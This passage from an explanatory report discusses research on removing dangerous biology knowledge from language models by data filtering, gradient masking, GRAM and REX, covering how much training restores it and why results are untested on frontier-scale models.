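Retained knowledge probably also speeds up relearning. The strictly filtered Wikipedia model caught up after 92 million tokens of biology, compared with about 137 million in the original training text, although the two kinds of training differ too much for an exact comparison. Restoring dangerous knowledge after filtering or masking therefore takes a lot of training, and how much depends partly on how much related knowledge the developer keeps.

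### Untested at the frontier

The largest models in these experiments had 254 million parameters for selective gradient masking, 5 billion for GRAM and 6.9 billion for document filtering. REX has worked on a model with 35 billion parameters, but only by changing it after ordinary training. Leading models are much larger, and the trends so far don't settle how well these methods would work on them. Compared with an unfiltered model, removal became more effective as models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that this could reverse if very capable models can learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that a filter misses.

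GRAM also has to work with the rest of a production pipeline. Roland and colleagues measured how well their models predict text, not whether they can carry out dangerous tasks. They don't know whether training a model to follow instructions would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. When Anthropic published its summary, it had not used GRAM in any production model and was not sure it ever would.
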